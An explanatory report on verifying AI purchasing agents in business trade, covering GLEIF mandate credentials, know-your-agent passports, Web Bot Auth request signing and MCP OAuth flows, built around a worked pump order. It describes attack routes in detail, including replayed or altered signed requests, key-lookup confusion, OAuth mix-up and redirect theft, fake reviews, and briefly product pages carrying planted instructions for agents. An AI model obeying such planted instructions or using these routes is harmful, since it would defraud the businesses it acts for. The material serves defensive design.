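2. A qualified vLEI issuer gives the manufacturer a signed credential for that LEI.
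3. The manufacturer's chief financial officer gets a credential that ties her and her office to the company.
4. The purchasing agent gets an identifier of its own. The officer's key log, a signed history of the keys she has used, records that she delegated it.
5. The officer signs an Agent Mandate Credential for that identifier. It might allow payments to named pump suppliers, up to 50,000 dollars each, until the end of the month.
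6. The agent sends the whole chain to the manufacturer's payment provider with the instruction to pay. The provider checks who issued each credential, looks for revocations, confirms that the payment is within the mandate, and pays.

The supplier could run the same checks on the chain before it reserves the pumps. The agent never needs the manufacturer's banking password, because the payment provider holds the account credentials and doesn't share them. The officer can withdraw the mandate. If the company dismisses her and revokes her role credential, a verifier that checks the whole chain will also refuse the mandate.

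An LEI record includes a company's name, address and parent companies. It doesn't show whether the company pays its bills, and a shell company can get an LEI. Kech's importer would also need a credential from whoever issued the import licence.

The mandate credential is still a proposal, and some of its basic features are unsettled. In one passage, GLEIF treats it as proof of the agent's identity and puts the limits in a second, linked credential, but an annex puts the limits in the mandate itself. An industry group has yet to define the mandate's fields or decide whether one agent may pass a mandate to another. Payment providers also lack a standard interface for checking the chain, and the paper says the model can't scale without one. In a planned pilot that closely resembles the pump order, an agent would match a supplier's invoice to the purchase order, confirm delivery and submit its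 mandate for payment.

Credential checks should be fast enough for a payment this large. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier already has the issuers' keys and revocation records, and several seconds if it has to fetch them all. The difference matters far more for x402, a protocol for small payments between programs, where the average payment in May 2026 was about 39 cents.

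GLEIF would also let the chain carry facts that change, such as which software the agent runs. That would help the supplier that didn't notice the weekend switch to a cheaper model. The cloud company that hosts the agent, an outside service or the manufacturer could sign these facts. GLEIF prefers the manufacturer, because the chain then leads back to an identifiable organisation, but the supplier would be relying on the manufacturer's own account of its software. GLEIF lists as an unsolved problem how to show that an agent is still running the configuration its owner authorised when it acts.

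If a check turns out to be wrong, the injured party will need a record of what the verifier checked and when. GLEIF leaves the contents of that record to future work.

### The European Business Wallet

The European Commission proposed the European Business Wallet in November 2025. Companies would use it to hold official credentials and present them to other companies and public bodies. GLEIF still described the framework as under development in September 2026. Existing EU rules let a company's identity data include its LEI, so a European wallet could feed into the chain above.

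The wallet would need additions before it could vouch for an agent. GLEIF says the wallet lacks ways to express delegation and chains of authority, and wants companies to be able to change an agent's powers without getting a new official credential each time. GLEIF has its own interest, since it wants the wallet to accept identifiers such as the one it runs. In February 2026, WE BUILD, a consortium whose members include Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, proposed extending the wallet's rules to AI agents but didn't set out a specific design.

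### Know-your-agent services

Banks already pay identity companies to check people ("know your customer") and firms ("know your business"). Some of these companies now want to check agents too. PYMNTS's *Trulioo Bets on a Digital Agent Passport to Keep Bots Honest* describes a "Digital Agent Passport" proposed by one of them, Trulioo, and the payments firm PayOS. This signed credential would show who built the agent, whom it represents and what it may do. Its issuer would check these details, then monitor the agent's behaviour and keep a risk score up to date.

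Independent authorities would issue and revoke the passports, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Identity companies, payment networks or industry groups could run them. An authority could revoke a passport immediately if the agent tried to exceed its approved spending, sent payments through high-risk places or acted outside permitted hours. To detect these violations, the authority would have to see much of what the agent buys, which adds to the privacy problem that a stable name creates.

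Merchants would use the score somewhat as lenders use a credit score, approving agents with high scores and accepting those with middling scores only for small purchases. The purchasing agent would need a high score to place a 40,000-dollar order, and a manufacturer that had just started using an agent might not have one. The passport would also contain a hash of the latest version of the agent's code. The supplier would see from the hash that the agent had switched to a cheaper model for the weekend only if the manufacturer kept the model's name and instructions in that code.

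Trulioo, the vendor proposing the passport, would earn money from the checks. Its chief executive, Vicky Bindra, concedes that no universal standard exists. PYMNTS also reports that card issuers and merchants will keep shifting liability for fraud onto each other until there is a shared directory of approved agents. A supplier would therefore want a contract setting out what the passport authority owes it for a bad passport.

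### OpenAgenet and ERC-8004

Other projects try to avoid a single commercial gatekeeper. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a network, now in a public pilot, that several organisations can run together. An agent's developer first proves that it holds the private key for the agent's decentralised identifier. A Registrar then reviews the application and signs a registration credential. A central service called Root checks that credential, the Registrar's standing and the agent's description before it accepts that version of the agent and publishes a signed record.

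Discovery services answer searches for agents only in fields they are authorised to cover, so a service authorised for manufacturing can't list medical agents. Members use a blockchain to record which Registrars and Discovery services are in good standing, and a committee can decide which ones qualify. Although the software is open source, an agent still has to pass checks by a Registrar and Root.

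Xu notes that registration proves a legal company is responsible for the agent only if the Registrar's policy and the credential say so. The pump supplier would therefore have to read the policy of whichever Registrar admitted the purchasing agent. It would also have to check how fully platform A uses OpenAgenet. At the lowest of the four levels of use, OpenAgenet only lists the agent, which doesn't prove that a live order came from it. At the third level, both agents tie their messages to their registered identities.

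ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has no Registrar to turn applicants away. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an agent to its identity registry, which stores a token that points to a file describing the agent. A second registry holds feedback from the agent's customers. A third records the results of checks by outside validators, which might rerun a piece of the agent's work and compare the answers.

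An entry in the identity registry shows only that some account registered the agent. Feedback could be more informative, but a thief can open fifty accounts, have each buy something trivial from his own agent, and post fifty top scores. The standard acknowledges that fake reviewers can inflate an agent's reputation. The supplier should therefore count only reviewers it has reason to trust. Reviews from three pump makers it already sells to would be more useful than reviews from a thousand unknown accounts. The token is also transferable, so a buyer could take over a record that someone else earned.

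### The vouchers compared on the pump order

| Voucher | What it checks first | What its statement covers | Who can withdraw it | If it errs | Use for the 40,000-dollar order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Control of a domain | The link between domain and key | The authority | Browsers may drop the authority | Good if the supplier already knows the domain |
| Agent provider | Whatever it asks at sign-up | The customer account behind the agent | The provider; each verifier controls its own list | Terms of service probably limit what it owes | Depends on the sign-up checks |
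| Card network | The provider and its agent | The agent's approval by the network | The network | The network's dispute rules | Little, if the buyer pays by bank transfer |
| GLEIF's proposed chain | The company, then its officer | The company, the officer and the agent's limits | The officer for the mandate; issuers higher up for their own credentials | Unsettled | The closest fit, once payment providers can check it |
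| Know-your-agent service | The agent's origin, user and permissions | These facts, plus a risk score | The passport authority | Unsettled | Useful for agents with a long record |
| OpenAgenet | Control of a key, plus the Registrar's review | Admission to one network | The network's operators | The record shows which Registrar approved the agent | Depends on the Registrar's policy |
| ERC-8004 | Control of a blockchain account | The link between an account and a description | The standard names no one | The verifier bears the loss | Little, unless the supplier knows the reviewers |

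### The dispute over gatekeeping

One argument for a central directory is that it spares merchants from vetting agents themselves. A small shop can't investigate every agent that visits its site, and if it lets them all in, it will admit some fraudulent ones. The networks offer it a single list of approved agents, and the company that handles its web traffic can check visiting agents against that list. If an approved agent starts to cheat, the merchant knows whom to contact, and the network can block the agent everywhere at once.

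The argument against this is that a network that can cut an agent off everywhere can do so by mistake, or to favour a partner. The directories may also come to affect more than card payments. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the web-traffic company Cloudflare has considered a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. An unregistered agent might then struggle even to read the price of a pump.

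Small developers have reason to worry about the entry requirements. A three-person company can fill in Visa's forms, but it also has to build the encryption, pass certification and wait for approval at each stage. A hobbyist with no registered business may have no tax number to give. Applying through an enabler saves some of this work but adds a second gatekeeper. Card networks have long admitted newcomers this way. Visa's *Third Party Agent Registration*, which covers payment firms and not AI agents, requires most applicants to have a sponsor that is already a Visa client. The requirements show that entry takes a lot of work, but they don't show how many developers this keeps out. If Ant International, Mastercard and Visa agree on shared certification, small developers will have fewer forms to fill in, but a refusal from one network might count against them at the others.

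Open schemes avoid these refusals but leave the checking to the verifier. A pump supplier that finds an agent in an open registry still has to decide whether to trust the information there, and most suppliers have neither the staff nor the data to do that well. OpenAgenet addresses this by bringing back reviewers, but spreads the reviewing across several organisations.

For trade between companies, GLEIF's approach avoids much of the dispute because the customer vouches for its own agent. If the manufacturer's chief financial officer signs the mandate, the supplier has little reason to care whether a giant platform or a three-person company built the software. But the customer then needs an LEI, and the 3.4 million entities that have one are a small share of the world's businesses. That requirement seems reasonable for a company that sends 40,000-dollar payments to strangers but excessive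 for a café that reorders cups.

Payment providers can't yet check such mandates through a standard interface, so a careful supplier in late 2026 would probably find the manufacturer's phone number in a business register and call to ask whether the order is real.

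## Proving which agent sent a request

A supplier can confirm one large order by phone, but if it receives hundreds of requests an hour, its server has to identify each sender. Web servers have long relied on the sender's network address and stated browser name, which are weak evidence of who placed an order for 200 pumps.

### Browser names and network addresses

A web request usually includes a User-Agent line, in which the sender's software gives its name and version. The sender can write anything there, so a thief's program can use the name of platform A's agent. An honest agent that drives an ordinary browser such as Chromium may also need to give the browser's name instead of its own so that pages display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

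A network address is harder to fake, because the server sends its reply there. But cloud companies own many of these addresses and rent them out, so the address on a request from platform A may identify only the cloud company. Platform A could buy its own block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner's use.

Platform A could instead share a separate secret with each supplier, but a purchasing agent that compares forty suppliers would then need forty secrets. Each supplier could also use its secret to forge an order from platform A, so neither side could prove who wrote a disputed order. Meunier and Major forbid shared-secret signatures in their protocol partly for this reason.

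### A signed web request

RFC 9421 is an internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, applies it to agents and other automated visitors. Suppose the purchasing agent sends this order to the supplier's server. (The example shortens the long values and leaves the secure-connection prefix off the address.)

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
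Host: sales.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="agents.platform-a.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472480;
    keyid="poqk..."; nonce="e8N7..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:

{"item": "water pump", "quantity": 200, "total_usd": 40000}
```

The list in brackets names the covered parts, which the signature protects: the method (POST, which sends data), the host, the path and the Signature-Agent address. The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, make the signature valid for eight minutes from noon GMT on 5 December 2026. The `keyid` is a hash of the agent's public key, the nonce is a random value that the agent uses only once, and the tag gives the signature's purpose.

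To sign the request, the agent's software writes out the covered parts, one to a line, and then the settings:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": sales.example
"@path": /orders
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "agents.platform-a.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796472000;
    expires=1796472480;keyid="poqk...";nonce="e8N7...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
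```

RFC 9421 calls this text the signature base. If *b* is the base, the signature is *s* = Sign(*sk*, *b*). The signature also protects the times, the nonce and the tag, because *b* includes them.

To find the public key, the supplier's server downloads a key file from a fixed location at the Signature-Agent address and looks for the key whose hash matches `keyid`. It keeps a copy for later requests. The supplier and platform A don't need a prior arrangement. An agent can also add these lines to its requests when it fills in an ordinary checkout page. Agents placed most of their orders on Forter's network in late November by filling in such pages.

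### Cloudflare's seven checks

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. Each network publishes its registered agents' public keys in its directory, and Cloudflare can check signatures for merchants. Lohe and Allen list seven checks that Cloudflare runs for both schemes in *Securing agentic commerce*. Suppose the manufacturer pays for the pumps by card, and its agent sends the request above with the tag `agent-payer-auth`.

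1. Cloudflare confirms that the Signature-Input and Signature lines are present. This catches a program that only copies the agent's User-Agent name.
2. It looks up the key by its `keyid`, in its own saved copies or in the directory. This catches a thief who signs with a key that the network never registered.
3. It confirms that the current time falls between `created` and `expires`. This catches a request that someone recorded at noon and sent again at 12:09.
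4. It checks that nobody has used the nonce before. This catches a copy sent at 12:03, which would otherwise order another 200 pumps.
5. It checks the tag, which should be `agent-browser-auth` for looking at products and `agent-payer-auth` for paying. This catches an agent that presents a browsing signature at the checkout.
6. It rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived. If someone has changed the path from `/orders` to `/refunds`, the rebuilt base *b′* will contain `/refunds`.
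7. It computes Verify(*pk*, *b′*, *s*). This catches the changed path, and also a signature that someone made up or copied from another request.

If two servers each look for the nonce and then record it, two copies of the same request that arrive together can both pass the check. Meunier and Major say the verifier has to check and record the nonce in a single step, across every server that accepts the requests.

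The sample request that Lohe and Allen print would fail three of the seven checks. Its signature expired at 1 a.m. on 1 January 2025, which is harmless in an illustration. Its tag, `web-bot-auth`, isn't one of the two names in the fifth check. It would fail the seventh check because its signature value is identical to one in the test examples of Meunier and Major's draft, where it covers different parts of a different request.

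The two names in the list of checks, `agent-browser-auth` and `agent-payer-auth`, are probably the right ones for Visa's protocol. They also appear in Cloudflare's *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*, a guide to an experimental merchant toolkit that Cloudflare tested against Visa's reference code. The toolkit accepts only `agent-browser-auth` on product pages and only `agent-payer-auth` at the checkout. The tag in the sample is the general one for Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare tells developers of other bots to use it in its *Web Bot Auth* documentation.

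Meunier and Major require the tag `web-bot-auth` and let servers discard signatures with any other tag. A shopping agent may therefore have to attach a general signature and one for the card network to the same request, which RFC 9421 allows.

Cloudflare's reference shop passed all eleven of the toolkit's tests. The tests include a repeated request, an expired request, a signature that lasts too long, an unknown key, and the wrong tag on each kind of page. They don't include a forged signature or an altered order, so a merchant should add tests for both before relying on the test suite.

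### What the supplier learns about the sender

After a successful check under Web Bot Auth, the supplier knows that someone with a key published at platform A's address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They expect the agent provider to own the key. If platform A signs for all its customers with one key, the supplier can't tell the manufacturer's purchasing agent from another customer's. Platform A would need a separate key and directory for each agent it wanted others to tell apart.

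The address identifies the agent, so platform A can replace its keys without losing its history with the supplier. After platform A removes an old key from the file, a supplier with a saved copy will keep accepting that key until it refreshes the copy. In the draft's example, that copy may be a day old.

A supplier that saves keys must also record which address each one came from. Suppose a thief publishes a key at his own address and sends the supplier a harmless signed request, and the supplier saves the key. The thief then signs an order with the same key but puts platform A's address in the Signature-Agent line. If the supplier's server looks up keys by `keyid` alone, it will find the thief's key, verify the signature and credit the order to platform A. Platform A could neither notice nor stop this, because the server never fetches platform A's key file.

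The lookup creates another risk because the sender picks the address that the supplier's server will visit. A thief could enter an address inside the supplier's own network and use the server to reach systems that outsiders can't. Meunier and Major advise servers to refuse private addresses and to limit the duration and size of downloads.

Sometimes the server can't get the key, for example because platform A's site is down. The draft treats this result as "unverified" rather than as an invalid signature, since an outage isn't evidence of fraud. A shop might let such a visitor read prices but hold any order until the key file is available again.

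### The signature leaves out the order

The signature base above does not include the product, quantity or price. Suppose a thief has broken into a machine that relays the supplier's traffic. Encryption protects the connections on either side of that machine, but the machine itself can read and change each request. The thief changes the quantity from 200 to 2,000 and the total to match. The method, host, path and settings are the same, so *b′* = *b* and Verify returns true. The nonce check also passes, because the original request never arrived and the nonce is still unused.

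To protect the order, the agent can put a hash of the body, *d* = SHA-256(body), in the Content-Digest header and include that header in the parts of the request it signs. The supplier then has to check the signature and confirm that the body it received hashes to *d*. If the supplier skips the second check, the thief can change the order, leave *d* in place and still pass the signature check.

Web Bot Auth doesn't require this hash. Most automated requests only fetch a page and have no body, and Meunier and Major didn't want to force every agent to hold a whole upload in memory before sending it. Omitting the hash is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but a supplier should refuse any order whose signature doesn't cover the body. It can automate the refusal and list the parts it wants the agent to sign.

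The draft's minimum is even weaker, because the signature has to cover only the host and the Signature-Agent address. The signature then works for any method, path and body at that host until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Someone who copied a signed request for the supplier's price list could use its signature to order 200 pumps before it expired, unless the supplier also checked for reused nonces.

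### Visa's signed objects for the consumer and the payment

A shop also wants to know whose agent is visiting and how it will pay. *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), Visa's introduction to its sample code, lists much the same three questions as Birch. The signed request identifies only the agent, so Visa adds objects to the request's body for the user's identity and instructions. *Visa TAP Integration*, a guide from the separate Legal Context Protocol project, calls these objects Consumer Recognition and Payment Container.

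Consumer Recognition indicates whether the consumer has an account or has dealt with the merchant before, according to the launch announcement on Business Wire. The payment object is optional. In Cloudflare's example order, the payment data include a substitute card number and a one-time code, both of which Visa issues for that purchase. The code works only for that merchant and amount.

Each object has its own nonce, key identifier, algorithm name and signature. The agent, not the consumer, signs both objects with the private key it uses for the request. If a thief steals that key, or platform A's software has misunderstood what the manufacturer approved, the signatures on the request and both objects will still be valid. Visa describes a signed request as a way to verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act", but this part of the evidence is only the agent's own statement. The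 one-time code is stronger evidence because it comes from Visa, which asks the user to confirm with a passkey.

Data outside the two objects may be unsigned, and Legal Context Protocol warns that someone could then replace it without anyone noticing. In Cloudflare's example, the list of goods and the delivery address sit next to the payment data. A thief would probably fail to change the total, since the code is tied to the amount, but could change the delivery address unless the agent had also signed a hash of the whole body.

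Visa's introduction mentions that an agent can also send customer details, such as an email address or loyalty number, in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. The `@path` component leaves out the query string, and the sample signature that Lohe and Allen print covers only the host and path. A thief could therefore swap in another customer's loyalty number without invalidating that signature. Cloudflare's guide assumes that the signature covers these details, so a merchant should confirm that each request lists them among its covered parts.

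Even if a request passes every check, the card issuer can still decline the payment for lack of funds or suspected fraud, as with any other card purchase.

### Where Web Bot Auth stands as a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its Web Bot Auth working group published its first draft of the protocol on 1 September 2026, replacing one that Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google had submitted as individuals. The group intends its draft to become a standard but hasn't yet sent it to the IETF's steering group for approval. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

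Companies have adopted the protocol anyway. In November 2025, AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its web firewall would allow agents with verified signatures by default. Scrapers can sign their requests too, so a shop that keeps this setting may let them through.

Early adoption has also left several versions in use. Older software writes the Signature-Agent address in a different format, which the current draft lets servers accept. The draft now requires the Signature-Agent line on every signed request, but the sample from Lohe and Allen doesn't have it.

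### What software holds the key

A thief who copies platform A's private key can sign orders that pass all these checks, so it matters which programs can use the key. Workload identity and hardware attestation are established ways to tie a key to running software.

A workload is a running program, such as the service on which platform A operates its agents. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A small SPIRE program runs on each of platform A's machines and proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud company signed. When the agent service requests a credential, the program on its machine gets facts about the service from the operating system, such as its user account and a hash of its software package. If these match an entry that platform A's administrators wrote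 in advance, the central server issues a certificate, often valid for about an hour. The certificate identifies the service by platform A's domain and a path such as `/purchasing`. The service therefore doesn't need a long-lived password stored in a settings file, where an intruder could find it.

This works well inside one company because the same administrators write the entries and run the services that rely on them. The pump supplier would need to have platform A's root keys and know what its names mean. SPIFFE lets two companies exchange root keys, but each has to set up the connection first, and the manufacturer's agent may be comparing suppliers with no prior connection to platform A.

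The certificate also identifies the service, which may run agents for thousands of customers. The manufacturer's instructions are probably stored in a database, and the model may run on another company's servers. When the manufacturer switched to a cheaper model over the weekend, the service's software package and its certificate would have stayed the same.

Hardware attestation relies on the maker of the processor. The processor holds a private key *sk*₀ that the maker has certified. When a program starts in a protected area of memory, the processor computes a hash *h* of its code. The supplier sends a random value *r*, and the processor returns

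*q* = Sign(*sk*₀, [*h*, *r*, SHA-256(*pk*)]),

where *pk* is the public key that the program will use to sign its requests. The supplier checks the processor's certificate, confirms that *r* is the value it just sent, and compares *h* with the hash of a program it is willing to accept. It then knows that a genuine processor loaded that program, and that the program presented *pk* as its own. If the program created the matching private key inside the protected memory and never releases it, even the cloud company can't copy it.

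The supplier still has to find out which program *h* identifies. Platform A would have to publish its code, or pay an auditor the supplier trusts to vouch for the hash, and repeat this after every update. Web Bot Auth has no field for such a report, so the two companies would also have to agree on how to exchange it.

Platform A could also include hashes of the model file and the manufacturer's instructions. A supplier that had saved Friday's hashes could then tell on Monday that the model file or the instructions had changed, without reading the instructions. But the hash of the instructions would change even if the manufacturer only raised its price limit by a dollar, so the supplier couldn't tell a trivial edit from a reckless one. If another company runs the model, that company would have to provide its own attestation. None of these hashes covers what the agent reads while it works,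 such as a product page with planted instructions.

### The ServiceNow flaw

A buyer's careful handling of keys doesn't help if the receiving system lets people in without keys. On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT requests and other internal work, disclosed a critical flaw in its AI platform. Someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do, according to *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) lists the affected products as Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API, which other programs use to reach ServiceNow's chatbot.

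In October 2025, ServiceNow patched the systems it hosts, but customers that ran their own copies had to install the patch themselves. On an unpatched system, an intruder who impersonated a purchasing manager could have approved anything the manager could, unless a later step required separate proof of the approval.

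## Access tokens between companies

A signed request can show the supplier that an order came from platform A's software, but the supplier's order system also has to check what that software may do there. Online services usually grant this permission with OAuth access tokens.

### The roles in OAuth

OAuth lets a person give a program limited use of her account at a service without giving it her password. Suppose the manufacturer has opened a trade account with the supplier, and its purchasing manager wants the purchasing agent to use that account. OAuth gives each of four parties a role:

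- The manager is the resource owner, who can grant access to the account.
- The application that runs the purchasing agent is the client, which wants to use the account.
- The supplier's order system is the resource server, which carries out requests that come with a valid token.
- The authorisation server logs the manager in, asks her to approve the client's access, and issues the token. The supplier can run this server or hire another company to do so.

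Each permission is a scope, a short label such as `quotes:read` or `orders:create` that the supplier defines. With a token for `quotes:read`, the agent can ask for prices but can't order anything, even though the manager can. The supplier can also block the agent without locking the manager out.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the release of 28 July 2026, defines the MCP server as the resource server and the application that connects to it as the client. Most of its authorization rules are older than the release. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the release and notes that all apply ideas long familiar from OAuth.

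### One order under the MCP rules

Suppose the supplier opens its order system to agents as an MCP server at `orders.sales.example`, with an authorisation server at `login.sales.example`. The purchasing agent first asks for a price without a token, and the order server refuses. (The examples in this section leave the secure-connection prefix off addresses.)

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
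    resource_metadata="orders.sales.example/.well-known/
        oauth-protected-resource",
    scope="quotes:read"
```

The refusal keeps out callers without permission. It also includes the scope this request needs, so the agent doesn't have to ask for every permission the supplier offers.

The `resource_metadata` address leads to a file that lists the authorisation servers whose tokens the order server accepts. Without this file, someone would have to look up and enter the right login address for each of forty suppliers. The agent's software then downloads the authorisation server's description, which contains the server's name, called the issuer, and the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the software to discard the description if the issuer differs from the address that led to it. Otherwise a thief's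 server could give `login.sales.example` as its issuer and the thief's own address for collecting tokens.

Checking the issuer doesn't protect an agent that starts from the wrong address. If the agent took a thief's address from a copied catalogue entry, it would discover the thief's authorisation server, and the issuer would match.

Some applications already hold a password-like secret for a particular authorisation server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of July changes requires them to store the secret under that server's issuer and never use it with another server. Otherwise, a thief who broke into the order server could add his own authorisation server to the file and wait for agents to send him their secrets.

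The supplier's authorisation server has never dealt with platform A, so it next needs to identify the software requesting access. When the server and client have no prior relationship, MCP's preferred method is a client metadata document, a file that platform A publishes on its own domain. The file's URL is the software's identifier.

```
{
  "client_id": "agents.platform-a.example/purchasing.json",
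  "client_name": "Platform A Purchasing Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["agents.platform-a.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

A redirect address is where the authorisation server sends the manager's browser, along with the result, after she approves. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the server to download the file and check that the `client_id` inside exactly matches the file's address and that the redirect address in the request is on the list. An attacker who uses platform A's identifier therefore can't have the result sent to his own website. The last line of the file means that the software won't use a key to prove its identity when it collects the token. Platform A can choose a stronger setting and sign that request.

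A thief can still pass these checks by publishing a file at `thief.example` with the name "Platform A Purchasing Agent" and his own redirect address, because all the details in that file match. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the authorisation server to show the manager the host that will receive the result, and allows the supplier to limit the files it accepts to those from domains it trusts. Programs on the manager's laptop are harder to tell apart because they often use the redirect address `localhost`, which means "this computer". Another program on the laptop could use platform A's identifier and receive the result there, so the server should display an extra warning.

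The older method, dynamic client registration, lets any program submit a name and redirect address and receive an identifier. MCP now deprecates it but still allows it for older servers. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) describes its replacement, which is still an IETF draft and not a finished standard. A new version of the draft came out on 6 July, three weeks before the MCP release, but the release cites an earlier version.

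The agent's software now opens the supplier's authorisation page in the manager's browser. She logs in, reads which client wants access, and approves. An agent therefore can't give itself permission, and platform A never sees her password. The server then sends her browser to the redirect address with an authorisation code, a one-time value that the software exchanges for a token.

A thief might copy the code on its way through the browser. To make the copy useless, the software picks a random string *v* at the start and sends only

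*c* = B(SHA-256(*v*))

with the request for approval, where B is the same encoding as in a signed Agent Card. It reveals *v* when it exchanges the code. The authorisation server hashes *v* and issues the token only if the result equals *c*. MCP requires this method, known as PKCE, and the client has to stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it.

PKCE doesn't help if the software sends both the code and *v* to a thief. An agent that compares forty suppliers may deal with forty authorisation servers, and one of them could belong to a thief. When the agent starts a login with that server, the server can forward the manager's browser to `login.sales.example`, where she approves access to the manufacturer's account with the real supplier. The code comes back to the agent's software, which still has the thief's server on record for this login and sends the code and *v* there.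 The thief can then use them to get a token for that account.

To prevent this, the authorisation server includes its issuer in the answer that carries the code, and the software compares it character by character with the issuer it recorded at the start. In the example, the answer contains the supplier's issuer and the record contains the thief's, so the software must discard the code. Since July, MCP clients have had to make this comparison whenever the answer includes an issuer, but MCP only recommends that authorisation servers include one. If the supplier's server leaves it out, and the thief's server never declared that it would send one, the client continues and the attack works. A later release is expected to make the issuer compulsory.

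The software also has to name the server where it will use the token, both when it asks for approval and when it collects the token. The order server must reject any token meant for a different server. Suppose a trade marketplace runs one authorisation server for many suppliers. Without this rule, a dishonest supplier could take the token the agent had sent it and order goods from a competitor in the manufacturer's name. The order server also must not forward the agent's token to another company's system, such as a shipper's, and needs a separate token for that. The rule works only if the authorisation server supports tokens restricted to a single server, and some may not. It also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was meant for.

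Once the agent has its price, it tries to place the order. Its token covers only `quotes:read`, so the order server refuses again, this time returning the error `insufficient_scope` and the required scope, `orders:create`. The software goes back to the authorisation server and asks for both scopes, because a token for the new one alone would no longer let it check prices. It must give up after a few failed attempts. Because the software asks for scopes in stages, the manager doesn't have to give ordering power to an agent that may only ever collect quotes.

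### What the supplier learns from a token

Sample code in the Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for Python developers, shows what an authorisation server might record about each token. For the pump order, the record would look like this:

```
client_id:   agents.platform-a.example/purchasing.json
subject:     buyer-4471
scopes:      quotes:read orders:create
resource:    orders.sales.example
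expires_at:  1796472300
```

The supplier can see which software has permission, whose account it is using, what it may do, on which server, and until when. If platform A publishes one file for all its customers, only the account number, `buyer-4471`, identifies the manufacturer. How much the supplier knows about the manufacturer depends on what it checked when the manager signed up, and OAuth has no rules for those checks. For a first order between companies with no existing relationship, the manager would have to open an account before any of the steps above could finish.

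The record doesn't include the task, so it would be the same whether the manager asked for 200 pumps at no more than 40,000 dollars or for one replacement pump. The scope `orders:create` would also allow an order for 400,000 dollars. The supplier could define a scope with a spending limit, but the other thirty-nine suppliers would probably use different labels or none. The record also doesn't show whether the purchasing agent passed the job to another agent before the order arrived.

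### How many MCP servers require authentication

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can skip all these steps and answer every caller. Several scans have tried to measure how common this is. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes the most quoted one, a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) each report a larger measurement.

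| Scan | Servers found | Servers checked | Usable without any credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | 1,862 | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Zhou and colleagues, published May 2026 | 7,973 | 7,973 | 3,233 (41%) |
| Padilla, run of 21 July 2026 | 464 | 464 | 106 (23%) |

Goldberg concludes that none of the servers were secure, but his team checked only 6% of them by hand. They asked each of these servers for its list of tools but didn't use any. The search also favoured open servers, because it looked for ones that answered a greeting from a caller with no credential. At least 119 servers listed their tools for anyone who asked, but the scan can't show what share of all MCP servers did.

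Zhou and colleagues found that 41% of public servers required no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key. Their 41% is the best available estimate for public servers because they classified every server they found. The open servers they looked at more closely were mostly tests and demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave any caller access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

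Padilla also reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, and at one point calls these servers unauthenticated. That overstates the problem, because some of them required a fixed token or an API key (a password for programs). Of the servers Zhou and colleagues scanned, 70% lacked OAuth. The set of servers also changes quickly: 193 of the 464 in Padilla's scan had disappeared three days later. None of the three scans covers servers inside company networks.

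Censys, which scans the internet continuously, found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. It had started looking only on 24 April, so some of that growth came from finding servers that already existed. Its report, *MCP Servers on the Internet*, does not measure what share of servers require a login. Judging by the names of their tools, 356 of the 12,520 services handled online shopping and nine processed payments, so few public MCP servers could have taken a payment from the manufacturer.

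### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth (the match with Goldberg's number is a coincidence). Every one had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. They could test only servers that allowed dynamic client registration and let an outsider complete a login, so the result may not hold for servers that admit only clients they already know.

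On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. A thief could register his own address, send the manager a link to the supplier's genuine login page, and receive the authorisation code when she approved the request. On 81 servers, the client could leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it, so a stolen code was often enough to get a token. Six servers accepted the same code twice. The researchers stopped before taking over any real accounts, but several vendors confirmed the flaws, and nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

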